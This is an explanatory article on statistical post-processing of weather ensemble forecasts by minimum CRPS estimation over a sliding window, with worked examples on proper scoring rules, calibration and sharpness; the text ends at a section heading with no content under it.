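# Fitting distributional forecasts by minimising the continuous ranked probability score over a sliding training window

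## What is a distributional forecast, and how is one fitted on recent data?

A distributional forecast gives a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed at a weather station, whereas a point forecast gives a single number. The distribution is useful when costs depend on the size of the forecast error. Over a range of wind speeds, a turbine's output rises with the cube of the speed, so a wind 10% stronger than expected produces about a third more power. Hering and Genton, in *Powering Up With Space-Time Wind Forecasting* (2010), point out that grid managers who order too much or too little electricity from other sources can face severe fines. A manager who knows the probability of each wind speed can choose a reserve accordingly.

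One standard way to produce such forecasts comes from meteorology. The forecaster assumes a family of distributions (for wind speed, often a normal distribution cut off below zero) and uses a few coefficients to relate its centre and width to a few predictors. Every day the forecaster re-estimates those coefficients from the most recent days, choosing the values that give the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a penalty that compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value. This method suits weather forecasting well because computer models supply the predictors and the observation for each forecast is available within days.

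### Several model runs, one distribution

*Calibration of Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2014) gives an example from The Dalles, Oregon. The University of Washington had eight model forecasts, made 48 hours ahead, of the maximum wind speed there on 14 June 2003. They ranged from 10.1 to 13.3 knots (a knot is 0.514 metres per second). A statistical correction turned them into a probability distribution with a median of 15.3 knots. The observed maximum was 18 knots.

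Such a set of runs, which start from slightly different estimates of the current weather or use slightly different versions of the model, is an ensemble, and each run is a member. The lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it is about, here 48 hours. The distribution that the forecaster finally issues is the predictive distribution, and there are several equivalent ways to write it down:

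- The cumulative distribution function F gives, for any speed x, the probability that the wind will be at most x.
- The density is the slope of F. The area under the density between two speeds is the probability that the wind will fall between them.
- The τ-quantile is the smallest value at which F reaches τ. The median is the 0.5-quantile, and a 90% central prediction interval runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile.

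For The Dalles, Gneiting gives a 77.8% interval because that is the fair level to compare with the range of an eight-member ensemble. An observation can fall below all eight members, above them all, or in one of the seven gaps between them, which makes nine possible places. If the observation and the members were draws from the same distribution, each place would be equally likely, and the ensemble's range would contain the observation seven times in nine, or 77.8%. For five members the matching level is two-thirds.

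### Why the raw ensemble needs correcting

The observation at The Dalles lay above all eight members. That alone proves little, since the observation would fall outside the range of even a perfect eight-member ensemble on two days in nine. The case for correction comes from large collections of forecasts, which show two faults. One is bias, a tendency to err in the same direction. The other is underdispersion, which means that the members differ less from each other than from the observed weather.

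Both faults persist in current systems. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, examined wind speed forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) at 9,246 stations around the world, for July to November 2025. ECMWF runs two 50-member ensembles, one from a physical model of the atmosphere and one from a machine-learning model. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersed and slightly biased, with observations too often near the bottom of the ensemble or below it. The faults shrank as the lead time grew, and they were milder in the physical model at every lead time shown. Some of the mismatch probably arises because a grid cell 9 or 30 kilometres across cannot represent local terrain, such as the ridge a station stands on.

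Correcting the bias alone does not solve the problem. Forecasters have used regression since the early 1970s to turn one model forecast into a better single number. Gneiting points out that if each ensemble member is separately replaced with the average outcome that followed such forecasts in the past, the new ensemble is bound to be too narrow, because an average leaves out the scatter around it.

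### The regression equations

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), also called non-homogeneous regression, corrects the centre and the width together. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (2005), introduced it. An ordinary regression of past observations on past forecasts already yields a distribution of sorts, a normal curve centred on the regression estimate with the past mean squared error as its variance. But that width is the same every day, whether the members agree or scatter. EMOS lets it vary with the ensemble:

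μ = a + b · x̄

σ² = c + d · S²

Here x̄ is the ensemble mean and S² is the ensemble variance. For temperature or pressure, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a normal predictive distribution. For wind speed, they are the location and scale of a truncated normal distribution, meaning the mean and standard deviation of the normal curve before the forecaster cuts it off at zero and rescales the rest.

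The coefficients a and b together change the ensemble mean by a + (b − 1) · x̄, so a alone is not the bias. With a = 1.0 m/s and b = 0.8, an ensemble mean of 2.5 m/s rises by 0.5 m/s, a mean of 5 m/s stays the same, and a mean of 10 m/s falls by 1.0 m/s. If the ensemble held no information about the coming wind, the best b would be zero and a would be the typical wind speed of the training days.

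The coefficient c is the variance that remains when all members agree exactly, and d determines how much the forecast variance increases with the ensemble variance. The fitted d is clearly positive when wide ensembles tend to precede large errors, and falls to about zero when spread and error are unrelated, which makes the forecast's width constant. Neither coefficient may be negative, because a variance cannot be. Kocsis and Baran guarantee this by writing the equations with b², c² and d² and searching over b, c and d without limits. Other studies differ in such details. For example, *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026) relates σ to the ensemble's standard deviation instead of relating σ² to its variance.

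A single b treats all members alike. That is right when they are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only by random perturbations, so that no member is better than another in any lasting way. When the members come from identifiable sources, each can have its own weight:

μ = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_M x_M

Many ensembles combine different groups of members, and the members of each group then share a weight. Gneiting treats the ECMWF system of 2014 as 52 members: one high-resolution run, one unperturbed control run and 50 perturbed runs. Giving each member its own weight would require 55 coefficients in total, whereas one weight per group requires six. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lakatos, 2025) uses the same approach to combine 50 runs on a 9-kilometre grid with 100 runs on a 36-kilometre grid. Each group's mean has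 its own weight, and the variance of all 150 members sets the width of the forecast distribution.

### The daily routine

With n standing for the number of training days, the forecaster does the following for each lead time.

1. Collect the last n days for which both the ensemble forecast and the observation exist. At a lead time of 48 hours, yesterday's forecast does not qualify yet, because its outcome is still to come.
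2. Search for the values of a, b, c and d that give the lowest mean CRPS over those n days.
3. Insert the mean and variance of today's ensemble into the two equations to get μ and σ.
4. Issue the distribution with that μ and σ, as a curve, a set of quantiles or the probabilities of particular events.
5. The next day, add the newest verified day to the training set, drop the oldest, and begin again.

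The n days form the sliding training window. Because the window moves, the coefficients adapt to the seasons and to changes in the weather model, but they are estimated from few data.

Step three is plain arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose that step two gave a = 1.0, b = 0.8, c = 2.8 and d = 1.2, and that five exchangeable runs put tomorrow's wind at 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 metres per second. Their mean is 2.5. Their variance is 1.0, dividing the sum of squared deviations by five. (Some authors divide by one fewer than the number of members. With an ensemble of fixed size this changes only the value of d.) Then:

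μ = 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0

σ² = 2.8 + 1.2 × 1.0 = 4.0, so σ = 2.0

An ordinary normal distribution with these values would put 6.7% of its probability on negative wind speeds. The truncated normal drops that part and divides the rest of the density by 0.933, so that the total is one again. This pushes its mean above μ. With φ and Φ for the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Hering and Genton give the mean as

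μ + σ · φ(μ/σ) / Φ(μ/σ) = 3.0 + 2.0 × 0.1295 / 0.9332 ≈ 3.28

and the τ-quantile as

μ + σ · Φ⁻¹[τ + (1 − τ) · Φ(−μ/σ)]

which puts the median at 3.17 metres per second and the 90% interval between 0.58 and 6.36. The probability of a wind above 5 metres per second is 17%, although none of the five runs went beyond 4. The central two-thirds interval, the one to set against the range of five members, runs from 1.47 to 5.03. It is somewhat wider than the raw range of 1.0 to 4.0, and it sits higher. Had the runs disagreed more, with the same mean but a variance of 3.0, the same coefficients would have given σ² = 6.4 and a scale of 2.53.

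Each fit is a small calculation, but there can be many of them. Kocsis and Baran fitted a separate model for each station at each of 15 lead times, which required up to 138,690 fits a day for each of two ensembles.

### The 2005 study

The 2005 paper supplied the equations and the name for step two, minimum CRPS estimation. Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour forecasts of sea level pressure and surface temperature in the Pacific Northwest of North America. Their ensemble consisted of five runs of one regional weather model. Each run took its starting state and the conditions at the edges of its region from a different global or continental analysis. Three analyses came from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, one from the Canadian Meteorological Centre and one from the US Navy. Because the members used different analyses, each had its own weight.

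The ensemble ran on 102 days between 12 January and 30 June 2000, and the team had 16,015 pressure and 56,489 temperature observations to check it against. They interpolated the model output from the four surrounding grid points to each observation site and fitted one set of coefficients a day for the whole region. To compare window lengths, they set aside the first 63 days and tested every length on the remaining 39. For the main results they used a window of 40 days, counting only days with both a forecast and observations. Because the ensemble did not run every day, the window for 30 June went back to a forecast issued on 15 April.

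The raw ensemble's range should have contained two-thirds of the observations, but it contained 53.9% of the pressures and only 28.7% of the temperatures. Removing each member's bias by regression reduced coverage to 40.7% for pressure and raised it only slightly, to 31.1%, for temperature.

For a test-period forecast at Hope Airport in British Columbia on 25 May 2000, the fit gave a = 135.61 millibars, weights of 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29, c = 5.74 and d = 0.00. The large intercept mostly makes up for weights that add to only 0.88. The zero for d reflects how poorly spread predicted error over the 40 training days, when the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was 0.11, against 0.33 for the whole half-year. The forecast's width therefore came from c alone, which gave a standard deviation of about 2.4 millibars. The resulting two-thirds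 interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, far narrower than the ensemble's own range of 1003.7 to 1016.8, and the observed pressure fell inside it. The corrected interval was shorter than the raw range in 28% of the pressure forecasts, even though the raw ensemble was too narrow on average.

The negative weight looks odd because it implies that a higher pressure forecast from one member lowers the combined forecast. Gneiting and colleagues trace it to the three members that started from analyses by the National Centers for Environmental Prediction. Their forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, which makes regression weights unstable. Gneiting and colleagues therefore tried a second version that sets negative weights to zero and refits. For Hope, this left only one of those three members, alongside the Canadian and Navy ones. The two versions forecast equally well, but giving all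 five members the same weight made the scores up to 7% worse.

A normal distribution suits pressure and temperature, but wind speed cannot be negative. Gneiting, Larson and colleagues (2004), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*, had already applied minimum CRPS estimation and a sliding window to wind speed two hours ahead, with measurements from three towers as predictors instead of an ensemble. They moved the probability that the normal distribution placed below zero to exactly zero. The 2006 version of the model used a normal distribution truncated at zero instead. Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2010), in *Probabilistic forecasts of wind speed*, extended EMOS to wind speed, using 48-hour ensemble forecasts of the daily maximum in the Pacific Northwest.

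## How does the CRPS score a distributional forecast?

To fit the coefficients, the forecaster needs one number for how well a whole distribution matched the single value that followed. The CRPS gets it by comparing two curves. One is the forecast's cumulative distribution function F. The other is a step function, written 1{t ≥ y}, which is 0 at every threshold t below the observed value y and 1 from y upwards. A forecaster who knew the outcome in advance would issue exactly that step. The score is the squared gap between the two curves, integrated over all thresholds:

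CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

F climbs gradually from 0 to 1, while the step function jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The gap between them is F below y and 1 − F above it, so *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) splits the score into the integral of F² below y plus the integral of (1 − F)² above it. Probability placed far from the outcome raises the score more than probability placed near it, because the gap then extends over a wider range of thresholds.

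The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most t, so the squared gap at t is the Brier score for that event. The CRPS integrates these scores over all thresholds t.

The five invented runs from the previous section (1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.0 metres per second) make the sum easy to do by hand. Taken as a forecast in their own right, they give a staircase that rises by 0.2 at each run. Suppose the wind turns out to be 3.5:

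| Thresholds (m/s) | F(t) | Step function | Squared gap | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 to 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 to 4.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The score is 0.64 metres per second. It has the same unit as the forecast quantity because the gap has no unit and the integral runs over wind speeds.

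A forecaster who had issued only the ensemble mean, 2.5, would have scored 1.0. For a point forecast, F is itself a step, so the gap is exactly 1 between the forecast and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, and the score equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, stress the practical benefit: the mean CRPS of a distributional forecast and the mean absolute error of a point forecast are directly comparable. (They define the score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. Most later work drops it.)

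### Two other forms of the same score

If X and X' are independent random draws from F, then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|

The term E|X − y| is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The term ½ E|X − X'| is half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, and subtracting it reduces the penalty more for forecasts with greater uncertainty.

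The proof in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) uses the fact that the distance between two numbers is the length of the set of thresholds that separate them. A threshold t separates two independent draws from F with probability 2F(t)(1 − F(t)). It separates a draw from the outcome y with probability F(t) if t is below y and 1 − F(t) if t is above y. Subtracting half the first probability from the second leaves F(t)² below y and (1 − F(t))² above y, which is the integrand of the original definition.

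For the five runs, the average distance to 3.5 is 1.2 and half the average distance between runs is 0.56. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.64 again. The average distance between runs includes each run paired with itself, at distance zero. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2018), in *Verification*, also give a "fair" version for small ensembles that leaves out those pairs, and here it gives 0.50. The first version scores the staircase itself, while the fair version estimates the score of the distribution the runs were sampled from, so a comparison between a small ensemble and a fitted curve can depend on which version the analyst uses.

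The remaining form works with quantiles instead of thresholds. For the forecast's τ-quantile q, the pinball loss is τ(y − q) if the outcome lies above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it lies below. At τ = 0.9, an outcome one unit above the quantile costs nine times as much as an outcome one unit below it, and the true 0.9-quantile has the lowest expected loss. The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels τ from 0 to 1:

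CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ pinball loss at level τ dτ

In the example the integral is 0.32. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) includes the factor of two, but the corresponding equation in Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen's chapter omits it, so anyone comparing scores from different software should check which convention each program uses.

### The formula for a normal distribution

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. With z = (y − μ)/σ, Gneiting and colleagues give it as

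CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

In the distance form, the first two terms, times σ, are the average distance from a draw to the outcome. Two independent draws differ by a normal variable with standard deviation σ√2, whose average size is 2σ/√π, and half of that, σ/√π, is the amount subtracted. The truncated normal distribution has a similar but longer formula. Exact formulas matter for fitting because the score is recomputed for every training day at every trial value of the coefficients.

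The forecast for Hope Airport provides an example. Its standard deviation was 2.40 millibars, and F at the observed pressure was 0.28, so z = −0.583. Then

CRPS = 2.40 × (0.256 + 0.673 − 0.564) ≈ 0.88 millibars

The centre of the forecast had missed by 1.4 millibars, so a point forecast there would have scored 1.4. With the same centre, a standard deviation of 0.5 would have given a score of about 1.1, and a standard deviation of 5 about 1.3. A forecast with standard deviation σ still scores 0.23σ when its centre is exactly right, and for very large misses its score approaches the absolute error minus 0.56σ.

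### Why the true distribution has the best expected score

A single day's outcome cannot show whether a forecast distribution was right, so forecasts are judged by their expected score over many days. A forecaster should not be able to improve that score by issuing a dishonest forecast. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest, in 1950.

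For the CRPS, the proof takes two lines. Let the outcome Y have distribution function G. At each threshold the step function is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its expected value is G. Hence

E(F − 1{t ≥ Y})² = F² − 2FG + G = G(1 − G) + (F − G)²

E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ G(1 − G) dt + ∫ (F − G)² dt

*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) gives the same steps in full. The integral of G(1 − G) depends only on G, the true distribution of the weather. It is the average score of a forecaster who knows G, and for a normal distribution it equals σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. The integral of (F − G)² is the amount added to the average score by issuing F instead of G. It is never negative, and it is zero only when F = G.

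The two integrals also show which mistakes raise the score most. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, the unavoidable part is 0.56. A forecast with the right width but a centre one unit off adds 0.27. Doubling the standard deviation adds 0.09, and halving it adds 0.05. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen plot the score for a range of normal forecasts and also find it more sensitive to errors in the mean than in the spread.

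The CRPS is strictly proper only if the distributions have a finite mean. If extreme values are so common that G has no finite mean, as with the Cauchy distribution, the integral of G(1 − G) is infinite. Every forecast then has the same infinite expected score, so expected scores can't be used to rank forecasts. Normal and truncated normal distributions meet the condition.

Because the unavoidable part of the score grows with σ, days with very uncertain weather contribute more to a mean CRPS than settled days do, even when every forecast is right. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a rescaled version of the score, which Bolin and Wallin proposed in 2023 to remove this imbalance.

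### From scoring forecasts to fitting them

The CRPS can also be used as a training loss because it is strictly proper. The average score over many past days approaches the expected score, so the coefficients that minimise the average should approach those of the true distribution, even when that distribution depends on predictors such as the ensemble mean. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a loss is strictly proper exactly when minimising its expected value always recovers the true distribution for each value of the predictors. Similarly, minimising squared error in ordinary regression recovers the conditional mean.

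The argument assumes that the model can reproduce the true distribution. Usually it cannot, and different proper scores then lead to different coefficients, as Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. The log score, the other common choice, therefore gives a somewhat different fit from the CRPS.

Propriety means that the true distribution minimises the expected CRPS, but the mean CRPS over a finite sample can still rank a wrong forecast first. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated outcomes from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, and scored five forecasters, one of whom issued the true distribution. Over 1,000 forecasts, the mean CRPS ranked the true distribution third. The forecasters were ranked in the expected order only with a million forecasts, and even then many differences were not statistically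 significant. A sliding window for one station holds a few dozen days, so propriety does not guarantee that a distribution fitted to it will be close to the true one.

### What goes wrong with an improper score

A loss can reward the wrong forecast even if it seems to favour accurate and precise ones. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster gets the mean right and sets the variance to zero. Training EMOS with this criterion would drive c and d to zero, reducing each forecast to a single number.

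Wrong probabilities for rare events barely affect the CRPS. If the true chance of exceeding some high threshold is 2% and the forecast gives 0.5%, the error adds only 0.015², or about 0.0002, to the expected score at that threshold. Multiplying each day's score by a weight w(y) that is larger when the observed wind was strong gives storms more influence, but it makes the score improper. If g is the true density, the expected weighted score is, up to a constant factor, the ordinary expected score for outcomes with density proportional to w(y)g(y). Since the CRPS is proper, the forecaster gets the best expected weighted score by issuing that reweighted distribution instead of g. For example, if a forecaster believes a gale has a 10% chance, and gale days have weight 1 and all other days weight 0.1, the best forecast gives a gale a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 53%.

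Discarding the ordinary days and scoring only the extreme ones can favour a worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. They compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who issued the same distributions shifted upwards by 2.5 units. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. Over only the cases above the 95th percentile, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. When the outcomes were more predictable because the forecasters had much better information about each one, the ideal forecaster also scored better on the extreme cases.

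Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, tested what happens when such a weight enters the training. They fitted truncated normal EMOS models to 48-hour wind forecasts from the UK Met Office's 18-member ensemble at 124 British stations. The training data were a fixed period, from April 2019 to December 2020, and the test ran from January 2021 to March 2022. One set of models minimised the plain CRPS. The other minimised the CRPS times

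w(y) = min[1, exp((y − u)/s)]

where u is the 90th percentile of the observed wind speeds for a group of similar stations and s is their standard deviation. An observation one standard deviation below u thus counted 37% as much as one at u. The formula came from earlier work on single-valued precipitation forecasts.

On the test data, the weighted models had a 9.5% lower weighted loss than the plain models. Their CRPS was 26.3% better on days when the wind exceeded the station's 90th percentile. But their Brier score for whether the wind would exceed that percentile, calculated over all days, was 18% worse. The weighted models predicted strong winds far too often, and the upper tails of their distributions were much too heavy.

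The weight formula implies an error in this direction. Below u, multiplying a truncated normal density by exp(y/s) gives another truncated normal density with the same scale and a location σ²/s higher. With σ = 2 and s = 3 metres per second, for example, the weighted loss is lowest when the forecast location is about 1.3 metres per second too high on ordinary days. The fit can produce much of that shift by raising the intercept a. More training data would not correct the error, because the biased forecast minimises the expected weighted loss. A forecaster who cares most about strong winds can instead attach the weight to the threshold t inside the integral, which keeps the score proper.

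## What do calibration and sharpness have to do with the CRPS?

A poor mean CRPS can result from a lack of calibration or a lack of sharpness, and the score alone does not show which. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, whatever the outcomes. Forecasts can be calibrated but vague, for example if they give nearly the same wide distribution every day. Sharpness alone is worth nothing, since anyone can get it by narrowing every distribution. The CRPS can improve even when one property gets worse, if the other improves enough.

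### PIT values, rank histograms and intervals

The usual check on calibration uses the probability integral transform, or PIT value, which is F evaluated at the outcome. For the invented wind forecast with μ = 3 and σ = 2, an observed 5 metres per second has a PIT value of 0.83, because the forecast probability of winds up to 5 was 83%. If F is the true distribution, the outcome falls below the 0.1-quantile one time in ten, below the 0.2-quantile two times in ten, and so on, so over many days the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts whose PIT values spread evenly in this way are called probabilistically calibrated.

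Forecasters usually draw the PIT values as a histogram. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) consider 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. The table gives three of the ten bars for outcomes from a standard normal distribution, along with the 90% central interval. N(m, v) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT 0.4 to 0.5 | PIT above 0.9 | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval |
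|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 3.29 |
| N(0, ¼), too narrow | 26% | 5% | 26% | 59% | 1.64 |
| N(0, 4), too wide | 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | 99.9% | 6.58 |
| N(½, 1), too high | 22% | 9% | 4% | 86% | 3.29 |

Underdispersed forecasts give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Overdispersed forecasts give a hump, and biased forecasts give a slope, which runs downwards from left to right if the forecasts are too high. The histogram also shows the coverage of an interval, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. With 20 bars, the 18 central ones make up the 90% interval.

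These readings are only hints. Suppose a forecaster gets the width right every day but places the centre one unit too high or too low at random. Each outer tenth of the histogram then holds 20% of the PIT values, which looks like underdispersion. Widening the distributions would roughly flatten the histogram but leave the centres wrong.

For a raw ensemble, the counterpart is the rank histogram, or Talagrand diagram, which shows how often the observation falls at each rank among the sorted members. An ensemble that is both too narrow and biased upwards, as ECMWF's wind ensembles appear to be, gives a U-shaped histogram that is taller on the left.

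Sample size limits how precisely calibration can be checked. With 100 independent forecasts, the observed coverage of a perfect 90% interval will typically be off by about three percentage points. Weather data are also rarely independent. Neighbouring stations have similar weather, and Gneiting and colleagues point out that this often hinders formal tests of uniformity. Even for ideal forecasts issued daily and 48 hours ahead, the PIT values of consecutive days may be correlated.

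Sharpness is easier to measure than calibration because it needs no observations. The usual measure is the average width of a prediction interval, which is also used outside meteorology. For instance, *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) reports the coverage and mean width of 80% intervals alongside the CRPS. When the width varies a good deal from day to day, the average hides that variation, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the widths. Methods for judging sharpness separately have had less attention than methods for calibration, according to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025). That paper derives a new measure from the Gini methodology, which is best known from the study of income inequality.

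### A flat histogram from a wrong forecast

Probabilistic calibration is a weaker property than it looks. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. On each day a number μ, which stands for the current state of the atmosphere, came from N(0, 1), and the outcome then came from N(μ, 1). Four forecasters competed:

- The ideal forecaster knew μ and issued N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and issued N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of the outcomes, every day.
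- The unfocused forecaster knew μ but issued an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ was +1 or −1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, which takes its name from the meteorologist who devised it in 2001, issued N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) or N(μ, 1.69), at random.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width of 90% interval | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
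| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms were essentially flat, and the coverage figures do not separate the forecasters either. Only the widths and the CRPS do.

The unfocused forecaster's histogram is flat because its errors cancel exactly. The forecast median is μ + ½ when τ is +1 and μ − ½ when τ is −1. The outcome falls below it 69% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second, which averages to 50%. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level p. The two forecasts are the same curve shifted by one unit, so if the p-quantile is μ + x when τ is +1, it is μ + x − 1 when τ is −1. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). Their average is the mixture's distribution function at its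 p-quantile, which is p.

Gneiting and colleagues use this example to argue that forecasters should maximise the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, had already stated this principle, but it counted a forecast as sharp only if its intervals were shorter than those of a naive forecast such as climatology. The 2007 paper conjectures, in deliberately loose wording, that following the principle amounts to finding the ideal forecast.

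The conjecture fails if calibration means only that the PIT values are uniform. The paper constructs a forecaster who meets that condition and is sharper than the truth. For example, suppose the outcome comes from N(0, 1) on half the days and from N(0, 1/16) on the others. On the first kind of day the forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 1/4), and on the second kind the same distribution at half the scale. The PIT values are uniform overall, but the forecast variances average 0.39, against 0.53 for the true distributions. A user who picked the sharpest forecaster with a flat PIT histogram would choose this one over the ideal one. This cannot happen with a forecaster who issues the same distribution every day. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if such a forecaster's PIT values are uniform, its variance is at least the average true variance.

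### Stronger kinds of calibration

Marginal calibration requires the average of all the forecast distribution functions to match the long-run distribution of the observations. The climatological forecaster meets this condition, but the unfocused forecaster does not, because its averaged forecast distribution has a variance of 2.5 and the outcomes have a variance of only 2. Since the condition averages over all days, forecasts that are wrong on particular days can still satisfy it.

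The conditional kinds sort the days by what the forecast was:

- Threshold calibration: among the days on which the forecast gives a probability of 30% to winds of at most 5 metres per second, such winds occur 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability and threshold.
- Quantile calibration: among the days with the same forecast τ-quantile, that value is the τ-quantile of the outcomes.
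- Auto-calibration: among the days with the same forecast distribution F, the outcomes have distribution F.

Auto-calibration is the strongest of the three and implies the other two. Under some regularity conditions, either of those implies uniform PIT values. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) works out this hierarchy and describes threshold calibration as the conditional version of marginal calibration.

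Sorting the days by forecast median reveals a flaw in the unfocused forecaster. Its median is 1.5 when μ is 1 and τ is +1, or when μ is 2 and τ is −1. The first case is more common because μ is more often near zero, so on days with that median the outcome falls below it 62% of the time instead of 50%. When the median is −1.5, the outcome falls below it 38% of the time.

Sorting by the outcome takes more care. A plain PIT histogram of only the windy days would slope upwards even for a perfect forecaster, for the same reason that scoring only extreme days misleads. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues use a conditional version. For outcomes above a threshold t, it replaces F(y) with

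(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

which is the PIT value for the part of the forecast distribution above t. These values should again be uniform. The check covers only how strong the wind was once it had passed t, so they also compare the number of exceedances that occurred with the number the forecasts implied. Forecasts can have a flat histogram overall and fail either test in the tail.

### How the CRPS weighs the two

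The distance form of the score, E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|, makes it possible to calculate what a fault in calibration costs. Let the outcomes come from N(0, 1) and let the forecast be N(0, s²). A draw from the forecast then differs from the outcome by a normal variable with variance 1 + s², whose average size is √(2 + 2s²)/√π. The subtracted term is s/√π, as in the formula for a normal distribution. Hence

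E CRPS = (√(2 + 2s²) − s) / √π

The score rises from its minimum of 0.564 at s = 1 to 0.610 at s = ½ and 0.656 at s = 2. *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, by Leutbecher and Haiden of ECMWF, uses a similar normal approximation to explain why the CRPS differs between sets of forecasts.

A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation s has an expected CRPS of s/√π, so when s varies from day to day, the mean score is the average s divided by √π. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) give this result for auto-calibrated forecasts in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*. Between two such forecasters, the one with the smaller average standard deviation always has the better expected CRPS, so for these forecasts minimising the score is the same as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

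A miscalibrated forecast can have a lower CRPS than a calibrated one. Suppose that the daily mean μ varies from day to day with variance 3, and that the outcome scatters around it with variance 1. The climatological forecast N(0, 4) is calibrated, and its expected CRPS is 2/√π = 1.128. An overconfident forecaster who knows μ but issues N(μ, ¼) scores 0.610. Even a point forecast of μ, whose PIT values are all 0 or 1, scores 0.798. The overconfident forecast scores better than climatology whenever the variance of the daily mean exceeds about 0.17, a sixth of the noise variance.

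So the principle requires calibration first, while in the CRPS miscalibration is one penalty among others. Which ordering is better depends on the user. A grid manager who takes the overconfident forecast literally and prepares for winds down to its 0.05-quantile will see the wind fall below that level on 21% of days instead of 5%. But the manager can use past data to correct the overconfidence by doubling the standard deviation, which lowers the expected score to 0.564. No such correction can add the missing information about μ to the climatological forecast.

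The CRPS is also fairly insensitive to small errors in width. In the same setting, a forecast with s = 0.8 scores 0.570, 1.1% worse than the ideal forecast, but its 90% interval contains only 81% of the outcomes. The stated goal of *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) is to make forecasts sharper without worsening the CRPS. Because coverage can fall substantially while the CRPS barely changes, the study also checks coverage and average width.

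### Splitting the mean score into three parts

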